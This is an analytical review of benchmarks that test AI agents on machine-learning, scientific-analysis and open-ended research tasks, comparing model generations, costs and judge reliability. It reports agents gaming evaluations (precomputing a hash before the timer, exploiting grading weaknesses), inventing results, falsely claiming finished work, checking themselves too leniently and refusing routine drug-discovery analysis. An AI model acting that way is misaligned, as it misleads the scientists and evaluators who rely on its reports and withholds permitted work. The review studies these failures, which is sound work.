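*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Both studies used problems where progress could be measured by a score. The newer paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that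 much of alignment research is hard to supervise. Automated work on such research could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Framing, execution and use of feedback

AutoLab, a collection of research and engineering tasks, gives the agent a correct program that is deliberately slow or otherwise poor. A script then scores the agent's final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. The 36 tasks in the seven-model study by Li and colleagues come from AutoLab and cover model development, software optimization, puzzles and low-level GPU programming.

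The study grades an agent's choice of direction (solution framing), its ability to write working code (execution) and its handling of good and bad results (feedback control). Li and colleagues calculate all three scores from the record of each run, without using a language model as a judge. The framing score depends on the best result so far in the early, middle and late parts of the run. The execution score includes a deduction for code that fails to build. The feedback control score combines the share of the best score that the agent keeps in its final version with how fully and quickly it recovers from setbacks.

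Execution scores varied least between models, from 0.880 to 0.967, while framing scores ranged from 0.473 to 0.612 and feedback control scores from 0.772 to 0.928. The agents' main weakness also depended on the kind of work. In GPU programming, they struggled to find a good direction (0.370). In model development, almost all their code ran correctly (0.985), but they had the most trouble keeping and building on their gains (0.743).

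These measures are objective, but two of them can be misleading. Framing is calculated from the task score, so a model with good final results will usually have a good framing score too, whatever the quality of its ideas. Feedback control can be high for an agent that tests few versions, because it has few chances to make its results worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested only about 2.5 versions per run, which helps explain its high feedback control score.

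The study also helps answer a question EdgeBench left open, whether agents benefit from what they learn during a run or only from the files they build up. About halfway through a run, Li and colleagues copied the agent's current program, removed all notes and comments, and gave it to a fresh session of the same model. They then compared the next version each session produced. For six of the seven models, the session that kept its history did better on average. The advantage ranged from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models. So agents learn something useful during a run, although the test covers only the next version.

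### Higher peaks or steadier results

NatureBench includes four pairs of successive models, each tested in the same harness. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 90, on which each model matched or clearly beat the published result.

| Models | Matched or beat | Beat by more than 10% | Gain in log-odds of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 33 to 43 | 11 to 16 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 25 to 40 | 8 to 13 | 0.7 |
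| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | 26 to 37 | 7 to 14 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 to M3 | 12 to 30 | 1 to 10 | 1.2 |

Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of five tasks could be due to chance. But the newer model did better in all eight comparisons. The series ends in mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Only repeated runs can show whether a newer model reaches results that the older one never could or just reaches them more often. On AutoLab, counting only the best of three runs shrinks the gap between the strongest and weakest models from 0.237 to 0.122. This suggests that about half of the strongest model's advantage comes from consistency.

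Whether extra attempts help the weakest model catch up depends on the type of task. On puzzles, the gap shrank from 0.150 on average scores to 0.074 on best scores, but in GPU programming it was 0.403 on average scores and 0.414 on best scores. The evidence is weak because there were only four GPU tasks. The reason may be that weaker models can already find good solutions to easier tasks, where the maximum score limits a stronger model's lead, while on harder tasks the stronger model finds solutions that the weaker one doesn't.

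Where agents differ mainly in consistency, paying for repeated runs can also close the gap. The best of three GPT-5.5 runs scored 0.772 on average, at a total cost of about $50 per task. This was better than the score from a single Opus 4.7 run, which cost $90. But this approach only works if an automatic test can identify the best run.

Written lessons can have a similar effect. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro received notes it had made on an earlier task, its average score rose by 0.093. In that experiment, 13 of 57 runs scored zero without the notes, and none did with them. Notes can also carry bad habits into later tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to fake a component on one task. On the next, it calculated a cryptographic hash before the timer started and returned the stored answer, which raised its score without speeding up the calculation.

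### How often agents find new ideas

Li and colleagues also checked how original the agents' work was. They took the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in total, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. People then reviewed every solution it had labelled as novel, and only three passed. Sixteen solutions exploited a weakness in the evaluation, and half of those were by GPT-5.5. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques.

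The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the highest-scoring models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Kimi had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how each part of the image was moving, shifted the pixels to match and then corrected the remaining errors. Each step was familiar, but the combination was unusual for this task. Three cases are too few to conclude that weaker models are more original, but they don't suggest that originality rises with score.

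The NatureBench analysis supports this. In 45.5% of successful runs, the agent turned the scientific question into a standard prediction problem, and 82.7% of successful runs relied on some form of general engineering. Runs that used the same broad type of method as the published paper matched its result 37.7% of the time, compared with 29.6% for other runs. Choosing a method that suits the science therefore seems to help, even if the method isn't new.

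Neither study shows how often human researchers' work would count as novel under the same rules, and most of that work also combines known techniques. In a small comparison by Chen and colleagues, a language model rated the experienced researchers' winning methods as no more novel than the agents'. The agents' methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power-seeking, while the researchers' scored 36 and 41.

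The team then ran two more agents that could test a method only if the judge found it novel enough. This raised the novelty scores to 64 and 66, and the methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. Both conditions used the same model, so at least some of the lack of novelty comes from what agents choose to try.

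## Scientific analysis and software outside machine learning

Most of the tasks described so far come from machine learning or reward a better prediction score, but much of the computing in biology, chemistry and physics has no such score. For example, a biologist who wants to know which genes are active in a cell has to process the raw sequencing data correctly, and an early mistake can spoil every later result without causing an error message. Several benchmarks now test agents on this kind of work. They start from existing data or code, so they leave out laboratory experiments, including robotic ones.

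### Gains on AstaBench since 2025

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the broadest of these benchmarks. It combines 11 smaller benchmarks, with more than 2,400 problems in total, in four categories: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and end-to-end discovery, in which the agent takes a research idea through experiments to a written report. Scripts grade some of the problems and language models grade the rest. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

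All the models in the table ran in ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The 2026 results come from Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026).

| Model | Results published | Overall score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 16.2 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 40.1 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 44.0 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.9 | $1.61 |
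| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 55.3 | about $2.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 58.0 | $3.54 |

The best score in this harness rose by 14 points in about eight months, while the cost per problem rose elevenfold. For OpenAI's models alone, the log-odds rose by 1.4 in the 15 months between the releases of GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by 0.4 in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The annual rate fell by about half, partly because the grading changed. Ai2 had to replace the model that grades end-to-end discovery, and the new grader is stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code. GPT-5's score of 44.0 comes from the more lenient grader, so the real gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is probably larger.

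Ai2 reports large improvements in coding and end-to-end discovery, but only moderate ones in data analysis and literature work. Most of Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 comes from end-to-end discovery, where it scored 10.2 points higher and took 54% more steps. A Claude model grades that category and may favour Claude agents.

About 73% of AstaBench's test problems are in computer science, so the overall score is weak evidence about other fields. The data-analysis category is more useful here. It consists of the DiscoveryBench benchmark, which Ai2 says draws on fields such as social science, biology and history. The agent gets one or more datasets and has to find and verify a hypothesis. The best score in 2025 was only 33.7, by o3, and GPT-5 scored 30.5.

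### Workflows and software from working scientists

In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a scientific version of its benchmark for agents that work through a command line. It has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, such as reconstructing an image or calibrating a sensor. Researchers proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers kept those that were scientifically realistic, possible to grade with a script and hard for current agents.

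Nine models each tried every task three times. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 10.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored lowest, at 3.3%. The reviewers selected tasks for difficulty, so these scores don't measure the share of scientific workflows that agents can do. Models score over ten points lower here than on Terminal-Bench 3.0, the software version, which is unsurprising given that selection.

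The gain of 1.3 in log-odds between two successive models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, is more informative. Task selection probably understates this gain, because the reviewers calibrated the tasks against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have removed tasks that those two models solved easily.

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair scientific software. It contains 119 repairs from 98 software projects in 20 fields. One task is to fix a bug in bedtools, a program that finds overlaps between stretches of DNA. When a sequencing read consists of several separate pieces, the program should compare their total overlap with a required minimum, but the faulty version checks each piece on its own.

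The agent can see and use some of the tests while it works. Other tests are hidden and change the conditions, for example with different data sizes, a different input order or extreme parameter values. A repair counts only if it passes every hidden test.

Opus 5 in Claude Code completed the most repairs, 47.9%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 42.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 40.3%. Qwen3.5-397B completed the fewest of the eight agents, 14.3%. About half of Opus 5's repairs failed, although they usually looked correct to the agent because its average score on the visible tests was 96.6%. They were often nearly right, since its average score on the hidden tests was 75.1%. But in scientific software, a repair that works only for the example at hand can produce wrong results for another user.

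### Rebuilding a biology study from raw data

A real study consists of many analyses that depend on each other. In each of the 20 tasks in *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets the raw data of a published biology study and has to redo the analysis. Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI for research, built the tasks. One task uses a study of how worms change when they lack a gene called TCER-1. The agent analyses two kinds of RNA separately, then combines the results to find genes that changed in both.

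CORE-Bench, which agents have saturated, provides working code. Here the agent has to write the pipeline itself, but the instructions specify the tools, settings and comparisons. Each task requires 4 to 14 output files, such as a table of gene activity, and there are 138 in total. For a table of numbers, the grade is

$$\text{score} = F_{\text{rows}} \times F_{\text{columns}} \times \text{CCC}$$

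where the two *F* terms measure how well the row and column names match the published table, with deductions for missing and extra entries. CCC, the concordance correlation coefficient, measures how closely the numbers agree. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if all the values are too high by the same factor.

A file needs 0.80 to pass, so one that scores 0.92 on each of the three parts fails with 0.78. This threshold may be too strict. Experts rated 25 files, and 0.80 was the average score of the files whose main biological meaning they judged intact, so some acceptable files must have scored lower. Koch and colleagues don't report results for people on the same tasks, so it is unclear how high a competent biologist would score.

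Thirteen models tried each task once in the same harness. An average run took 6.8 hours and cost $43. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, meaning it reproduced about half of the files. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored lowest, at 0.00. The table gives scores in percent for models that ran on at least two of the three newest benchmarks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench-Science | SWE-bench Science | BixBench3 |
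|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5 | – | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0 | 47.9 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4 | 40.3 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.1 | 35.3 | 47 |
| GLM 5.2 | – | 31.9 | 46 |

Opus 5 nearly tripled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench-Science but scored lower than its predecessor on BixBench3. The lower score was mainly because Opus 5 changed the required file format on three tasks, for example by renaming columns, and the grading script treated its output as missing. Without those tasks, Opus 5 would have scored 0.455 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.458. Even with this adjustment, BixBench3 shows little progress from one generation to the next.

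Kimi K3, an open-weight model, is also far behind on Terminal-Bench-Science but level with the leaders on BixBench3. Koch (2026) notes in Edison's summary, also titled *BixBench3*, that it scored only 0.01 less than GPT-5.6 Sol and cost 55% less. This may be because BixBench3 specifies the method, so a model gains less from being better at choosing one. But with one run on each of 20 tasks, differences of a few points may also be due to luck.

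### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95% per step, a 10-step analysis succeeds 60% of the time and a 40-step analysis succeeds only 13% of the time. To succeed half the time over 40 steps, the agent would need to get each step right 98.3% of the time.

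Agents can also check and repair their work. If they catch and fix a share *r* of their errors, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

The table gives the results for *p* = 95%.

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| Half | 78% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Repairing 80% of errors raises the success rate on 40 steps fivefold, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes. A small improvement in checking can therefore make much longer projects possible. But the formula only holds if the agent can tell when something is wrong. Crashes and missing files are easy to notice, while swapped samples or wrong units may produce a normal-looking table. On SWE-bench Science, agents almost always fixed what the visible tests revealed but often missed the rest.

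End-to-end discovery results on AstaBench fit the simple version of the formula quite well. The best agents in 2025 completed about 70% of the individual steps, and a typical project had about ten steps. If the steps are independent, about 3% of projects should succeed completely, and the best agent completed 3% of the harder set. Bragg and colleagues report a maximum of 5% in their detailed results.

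BixBench3 doesn't fit it. If agents reproduce 30% of the files that come directly from the raw data, and each further step also succeeds 30% of the time, the pass rate should fall to 9% at the second step and 3% at the third. This is what Koch and colleagues found, averaged over all models:

| Position in the analysis | Files | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the raw data | 56 | 30% |
| Two steps | 44 | 44% |
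| Three or more steps | 38 | 24% |

The pass rate rises before it falls. Koch's summary includes only the first and last figures, so the decline looks steady. A later file can pass when an earlier one fails, because the script grades each file separately and small deviations may not affect later files. If an agent overestimates the activity of every gene by the same factor, for example, the activity table may fail while the list of genes that differ between two groups of worms is still correct. The three groups also contain different kinds of files, some of which may be harder to match.

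METR's measurements suggest that the simple formula is also too pessimistic about long tasks. If errors occurred at a constant rate and agents never repaired them, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth, so the success rate falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. This could be because agents repair some of their errors, because some long tasks are easy for them, or both.

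Scores depend more clearly on dataset size than on the number of steps. On BixBench3, the average score was 0.37 for tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 for 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 for more than 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors have more time to accumulate when datasets are large or analyses are long.

Mistakes also take longer to fix when the dataset is large. An agent that finds a mistake can rerun the whole analysis on a small dataset, but on 200 GB a single rerun may take much of the 24-hour limit. Each agent had 32 processors, 128 GB of memory and a 500 GB disk, which left limited room for unpacked copies of the largest dataset (241 GB). Some of the drop may therefore come from the hardware. Running the same analysis on a small sample of the data would show how much.

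The failed runs suggest that being able to fix errors matters. In the worst quarter of runs, agents were about twice as likely as average to stop too early or to keep retrying a command that had already failed. Among the best 65 runs, one stopped too early and none kept retrying a failed command. However, the language model that identified these problems could see the grades, which may have influenced its judgments.

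### The same models on machine learning and other sciences

Few models have repeated results on both machine learning and other sciences. The table shows three comparisons, in percent.

| Models | Machine learning and coding | Gain in log-odds | Other sciences | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | AstaBench coding: 18.3 to 55.0 | 1.7 | DiscoveryBench: 13.2 to 30.5 | 1.1 |
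| o3 to GPT-5 | SUPER-Expert: 16.3 to 41.1 | 1.3 | DiscoveryBench: 33.7 to 30.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Post-training Qwen3-4B: 27.5 to 36.5 | 0.4 | BixBench3: 44 to 48 | 0.2 |

SUPER-Expert is the part of AstaBench where agents set up and run published machine-learning experiments. The first two rows compare models in the same harness, while the last row combines results from different harnesses.

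Progress was slower outside machine learning in all three rows, but the evidence is weak. The first two rows overlap, and SUPER-Expert has only 45 test tasks, so its scores are uncertain by about 10 to 13 points. The gain on BixBench3 could easily be due to chance, and gains in log-odds are only roughly comparable between benchmarks. Progress in other sciences can also be fast, as on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was 1.3.

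Differences between the sciences are even less certain. BixBench3 scores were highest in microbiology, ecology and immunology and lowest in neuroscience and cell biology, but its 20 tasks cover nine fields, or about two per field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 31.4% of attempts at mathematics tasks and 14.8% of attempts at engineering tasks. The benchmark averages 14 tasks per field, so a few unusually hard ones could explain that gap.

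### Why other sciences may be harder

Xu and colleagues sorted the failed repairs of all eight agents by cause. About half of the failures involved science. In 28% of all failures, the agent had the scientific concept wrong or incomplete, and in another 24% it understood the case it was working on but didn't apply the same principle to other conditions. The largest single group, 33%, consisted of ordinary software engineering failures, in which the agent fixed one part of a program and neglected the others.

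To test whether agents fail mainly because they lack scientific knowledge, the team gave two agents background information on 91 tasks, such as equations, expected properties and suggested repairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks with this information and 15 without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. In some cases the information seemed to mislead GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied on it instead of checking the code. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, may already know most of the science but have trouble applying it.

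Unclear specifications explain only some of the agents' failures. BixBench3 states exactly which methods to use, and the best model still reproduced only half the files. On SWE-bench Science, all eight agents did better on tasks that required them to find the cause of a strange result than on known bugs. Opus 5 succeeded on 65% of the strange-result tasks and 38% of the known bugs. Vague goals may matter more on DiscoveryBench, where the agent has to work out which hypothesis to test.

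Safety training can also lower scores in biology and medicine. In a Scale Labs test of 82 drug-discovery tasks, Opus 4.8 refused five or six at each effort setting, although these involved only routine analysis of published data. Changing the harness in the same test can shift a model's score by 18 points or more, enough to hide or create a gap between fields.

Data size has the strongest direct evidence as an explanation for low scores, because scores on BixBench3 fell by more than two-thirds when the data exceeded 100 GB. But it can't explain the low scores on DiscoveryBench or SWE-bench Science, where agents don't have to process hundreds of gigabytes of raw data.

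AI companies may also train their models less on this kind of work than on machine learning, where developers can easily turn their own tasks into training exercises. Ai2 reports that the company General Reasoning has already added SUPER-Expert to a platform for reinforcement learning. None of these studies varied how much a model was trained on scientific analysis, so the explanation remains untested. If it is right, the gap could close quickly once developers build similar exercises for biology or chemistry.

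## Open research questions judged by experts

The benchmarks in the last section all had something to grade against, such as a published table, a hidden test or a workflow a scientist had already run. Open research questions have none of these, so recent studies have relied on conference reviewers, the scientists who posed the question, or another AI model to judge the agent's paper.

### What acceptance by a conference shows

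*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three papers by version 2 of Sakana AI's AI Scientist went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's creators withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a paper on the system, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Lange and colleagues class the system's output as workshop-level research. They add that the *Nature* paper tested the system's AI reviewer on papers published after its training data ended, so those papers couldn't have been in that data.

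The Agentic Scientist, the 2026 successor, assigns ideas and experiments to different agents. One agent reads the notes from earlier attempts and proposes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, along with a plan and a list of checks. It isn't allowed to run anything. A second agent writes the code and tests it within a fixed number of evaluations. Several pairs work in parallel and share their conclusions. At the end, an auditing agent compares the numbers in the paper with the data.

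Lange and colleagues ran the system with several models and harnesses. They conclude from experiments that changed parts of the system that reliable autonomous research depends on the system's coordination as well as on the model. Working alone, the system produced an optimisation method that matched or beat the widely used CMA-ES on 5 of 7 previously unseen simulated control tasks. However, only an AI reviewer scored the papers the system wrote alone, and the paper accepted at ALIFE 2026 had human help.

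Acceptance by human reviewers is a noisy signal. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Agents also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of producing at least one accepted paper.

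### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues test agents with what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a study that is finished but not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The researchers who ran the study then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, after having spent months on the same problem themselves.

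The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first is about whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits that researchers control by changing the model's weights. The second concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the old. The task is to design an alarm for these drops that must work before anyone knows the correct answers and should ignore harmless changes in the data.

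The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each run had $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs and full access to the web. The deadline was five days, which the team later extended to six. People also fixed a fault in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper. The original authors gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
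|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The TabPFN paper's main claim was that signals from inside the model don't help to detect harmful changes. The agent had tried a few such signals, which failed, and concluded that none would work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On artificial changes to the data, the alarm beat two established methods with an AUROC of 0.76, but on real changes its AUROC fell to 0.60. (AUROC is the chance that the alarm ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.)

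The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, used hundreds of GPU hours, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Before the runs, twelve collaborators had given the team a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a "weak accept" or better, so the rejections were not very surprising. The engineering results were more surprising, because 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered another question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

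### Where the projects went wrong

Both agents gave up their best ideas too early. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it had some positive results from the first and dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on tests on small or artificial datasets, and never changed direction in the remaining days. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so every hasty rejection left them with a weaker one. One reviewer said that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

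The agents could send drafts for review to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the PDF. In fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised many of the experts' objections, including that the traits were hand-picked and the conclusions went far beyond the evidence. But it listed these alongside many minor points, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, which made the paper accurate but no longer interesting.

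The agents also misjudged their resources. Neither spent half of its model-use budget, although both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what was left. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS could have rejected them without review for that alone.

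Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in either final paper. Subagents invented or misstated results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

The logs show what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. The team describes the main failure as a lack of creativity and judgment, but some members see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of a first idea. The setup may also have contributed, because it required the agent to write a paper and gave it no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

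### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenClaw could also have been at fault. A bug forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost context each time. The team therefore repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness made by the model's developer, using a mode that coordinates several agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had only a few hundred dollars for writing and ran its main experiments on too little data. It made no new contribution either. It did do better than Opus 4.8 at finding and using a dataset with real changes in it. The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw caused the main failures, but a single run on one question can't show whether the newer model is the better researcher.

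Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied two papers, both of a kind that requires more creativity than much everyday research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The project's leaders, who are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, had to make many judgment calls in designing the study and interpreting the results.

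Reviewer bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the AI reviewer, which had no stake in the question, also rejected every draft. The sample size is a more serious problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team, says they plan to repeat the evaluations regularly and would like people who disagree with them to join the core team. Once the original papers are public, reusing the same questions would no longer be a clean test, so each round needs new questions, and scores from different rounds will be hard to compare.

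### Fifteen problems from laboratory scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave up some of that openness in *Into the Unknown* to test more models on more problems. The group, led from Carnegie Mellon University, worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. They also stated what a follow-up would have to achieve.

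One of the papers is about SNAP, a method for calculating the forces between atoms. The follow-up should replace the hand-made description of an atom's surroundings with a learned one. To count as a substantial success, it must match SNAP's accuracy on the more complex groups of configurations using at most half the training data. About half of the problems have no such numerical target. In one of these, the agent must choose its own experiments to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

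Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' wishes into detailed checklists, and the scientists then made 112 corrections to the checklists and task descriptions. A valid submission has to pass in three respects:

- Integrity: for example, every number in the paper must match the logs.
- Completeness: the paper, code and records contain everything the task asked for.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

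The agents were given all of these conditions in advance. They also had the original paper, its code and data, and internet access, with no time limit. The harness relaunched them up to five times if their work was unfinished. GPT-6 Astra then graded every condition four times.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. Inc. Russia reports that no submission met all the conditions but also that GPT-6 Astra produced the only "fully completed" work. Both statements are consistent with the paper, which says that one GPT-6 Astra submission was honest and complete by the checklist's definition but did not meet the scientist's conditions for success.

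Scores of zero hide differences between the agents, because a submission fails if it misses any one condition. Required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were inadequate in 128 submissions. These gaps make the results harder to trust, but they are partly a matter of paperwork. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets. The other 52 failed on other conditions, often because they departed from the required method or explained their results poorly.

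The all-or-nothing rule will also hide progress for some time, because failures add up over many conditions, as they do over the steps of a long analysis. With 20 independent conditions, raising the pass rate on each from 84% to 95% would raise the share of valid papers from 3% to 36%. The share of valid papers could therefore stay near zero through several generations of steady improvement in an agent, then rise quickly.

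### Larger gains in honesty than in science

The share of conditions each model met is therefore more useful for comparing generations. In the table, "Research conditions" covers both completeness and sufficiency.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met | Submissions with false claims of finished work | Submissions that passed on integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
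| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Each newer model met more of the research conditions than its predecessor. The log-odds rose by 0.3 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, by 0.7 from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and by 0.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Integrity improved less steadily. Its log-odds fell slightly from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, then rose by 1.9 from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. They rose by 1.7 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

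The newest models have improved much more at reporting their work accurately than at doing what the scientists asked for. Accurate reporting is still valuable because it lets scientists build on a paper that falls short of their request, without the line-by-line checking they would need to do if it contained invented experiments.

Opus 4.8 failed on integrity in all 15 submissions on the national-laboratory problems, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting by the same model. A single mismatch between paper and code is enough to fail there, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results. Their harness also included an instruction for the main agent to double-check its subagents. It would be worth testing whether that instruction improves results on the national-laboratory problems.

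In other respects the two studies found similar behaviour. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agents had checked their own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two problem sizes, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. Fable 5 then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and Fable 5 relied on it in every later review.

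In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and moved on anyway. On the SNAP problem, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method needed too much data and did worse on all three additional materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper with these problems unresolved, even though no deadline forced it to stop.

More time might not have helped, since each agent's longer runs scored neither better nor worse than its shorter ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the weakest agents, had a median run of 19.5 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to Inc. Russia, 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But the agents chose when to stop and may have worked longest on the problems they found hardest, so these results don't show what would happen if a harness made them continue, as EdgeBench does.

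### How far AI judges agree with experts

An AI judge gave all of these scores, so it matters how well the judge agrees with the scientists. Lee and colleagues gave the scientists papers that agents (Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) had written on the scientists' own problems, without saying which model wrote which paper. They split the scientists' answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the checklist covered each one and whether the AI judge had reached the same verdict. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

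| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the checklist | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The AI judge raised all of the scientists' criticisms about the goal, 78% of the major weaknesses they found and 48% of their criticisms about quality. The quality criticisms it missed were mostly about how the papers argued their case. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The AI judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it compared the method with many others.

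The perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison starts from the experts' criticisms, and a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with all of them. Kirgis and colleagues point out the same problem with their AI reviewer, which rejected two bad papers but might also have rejected a good one. Testing that requires both good and bad papers, and agents have not yet produced good ones. Unpublished papers by people could serve as the good ones.

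AI reviewers can also be too generous. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system whose automatic reviews rated its papers higher than human reviewers did.

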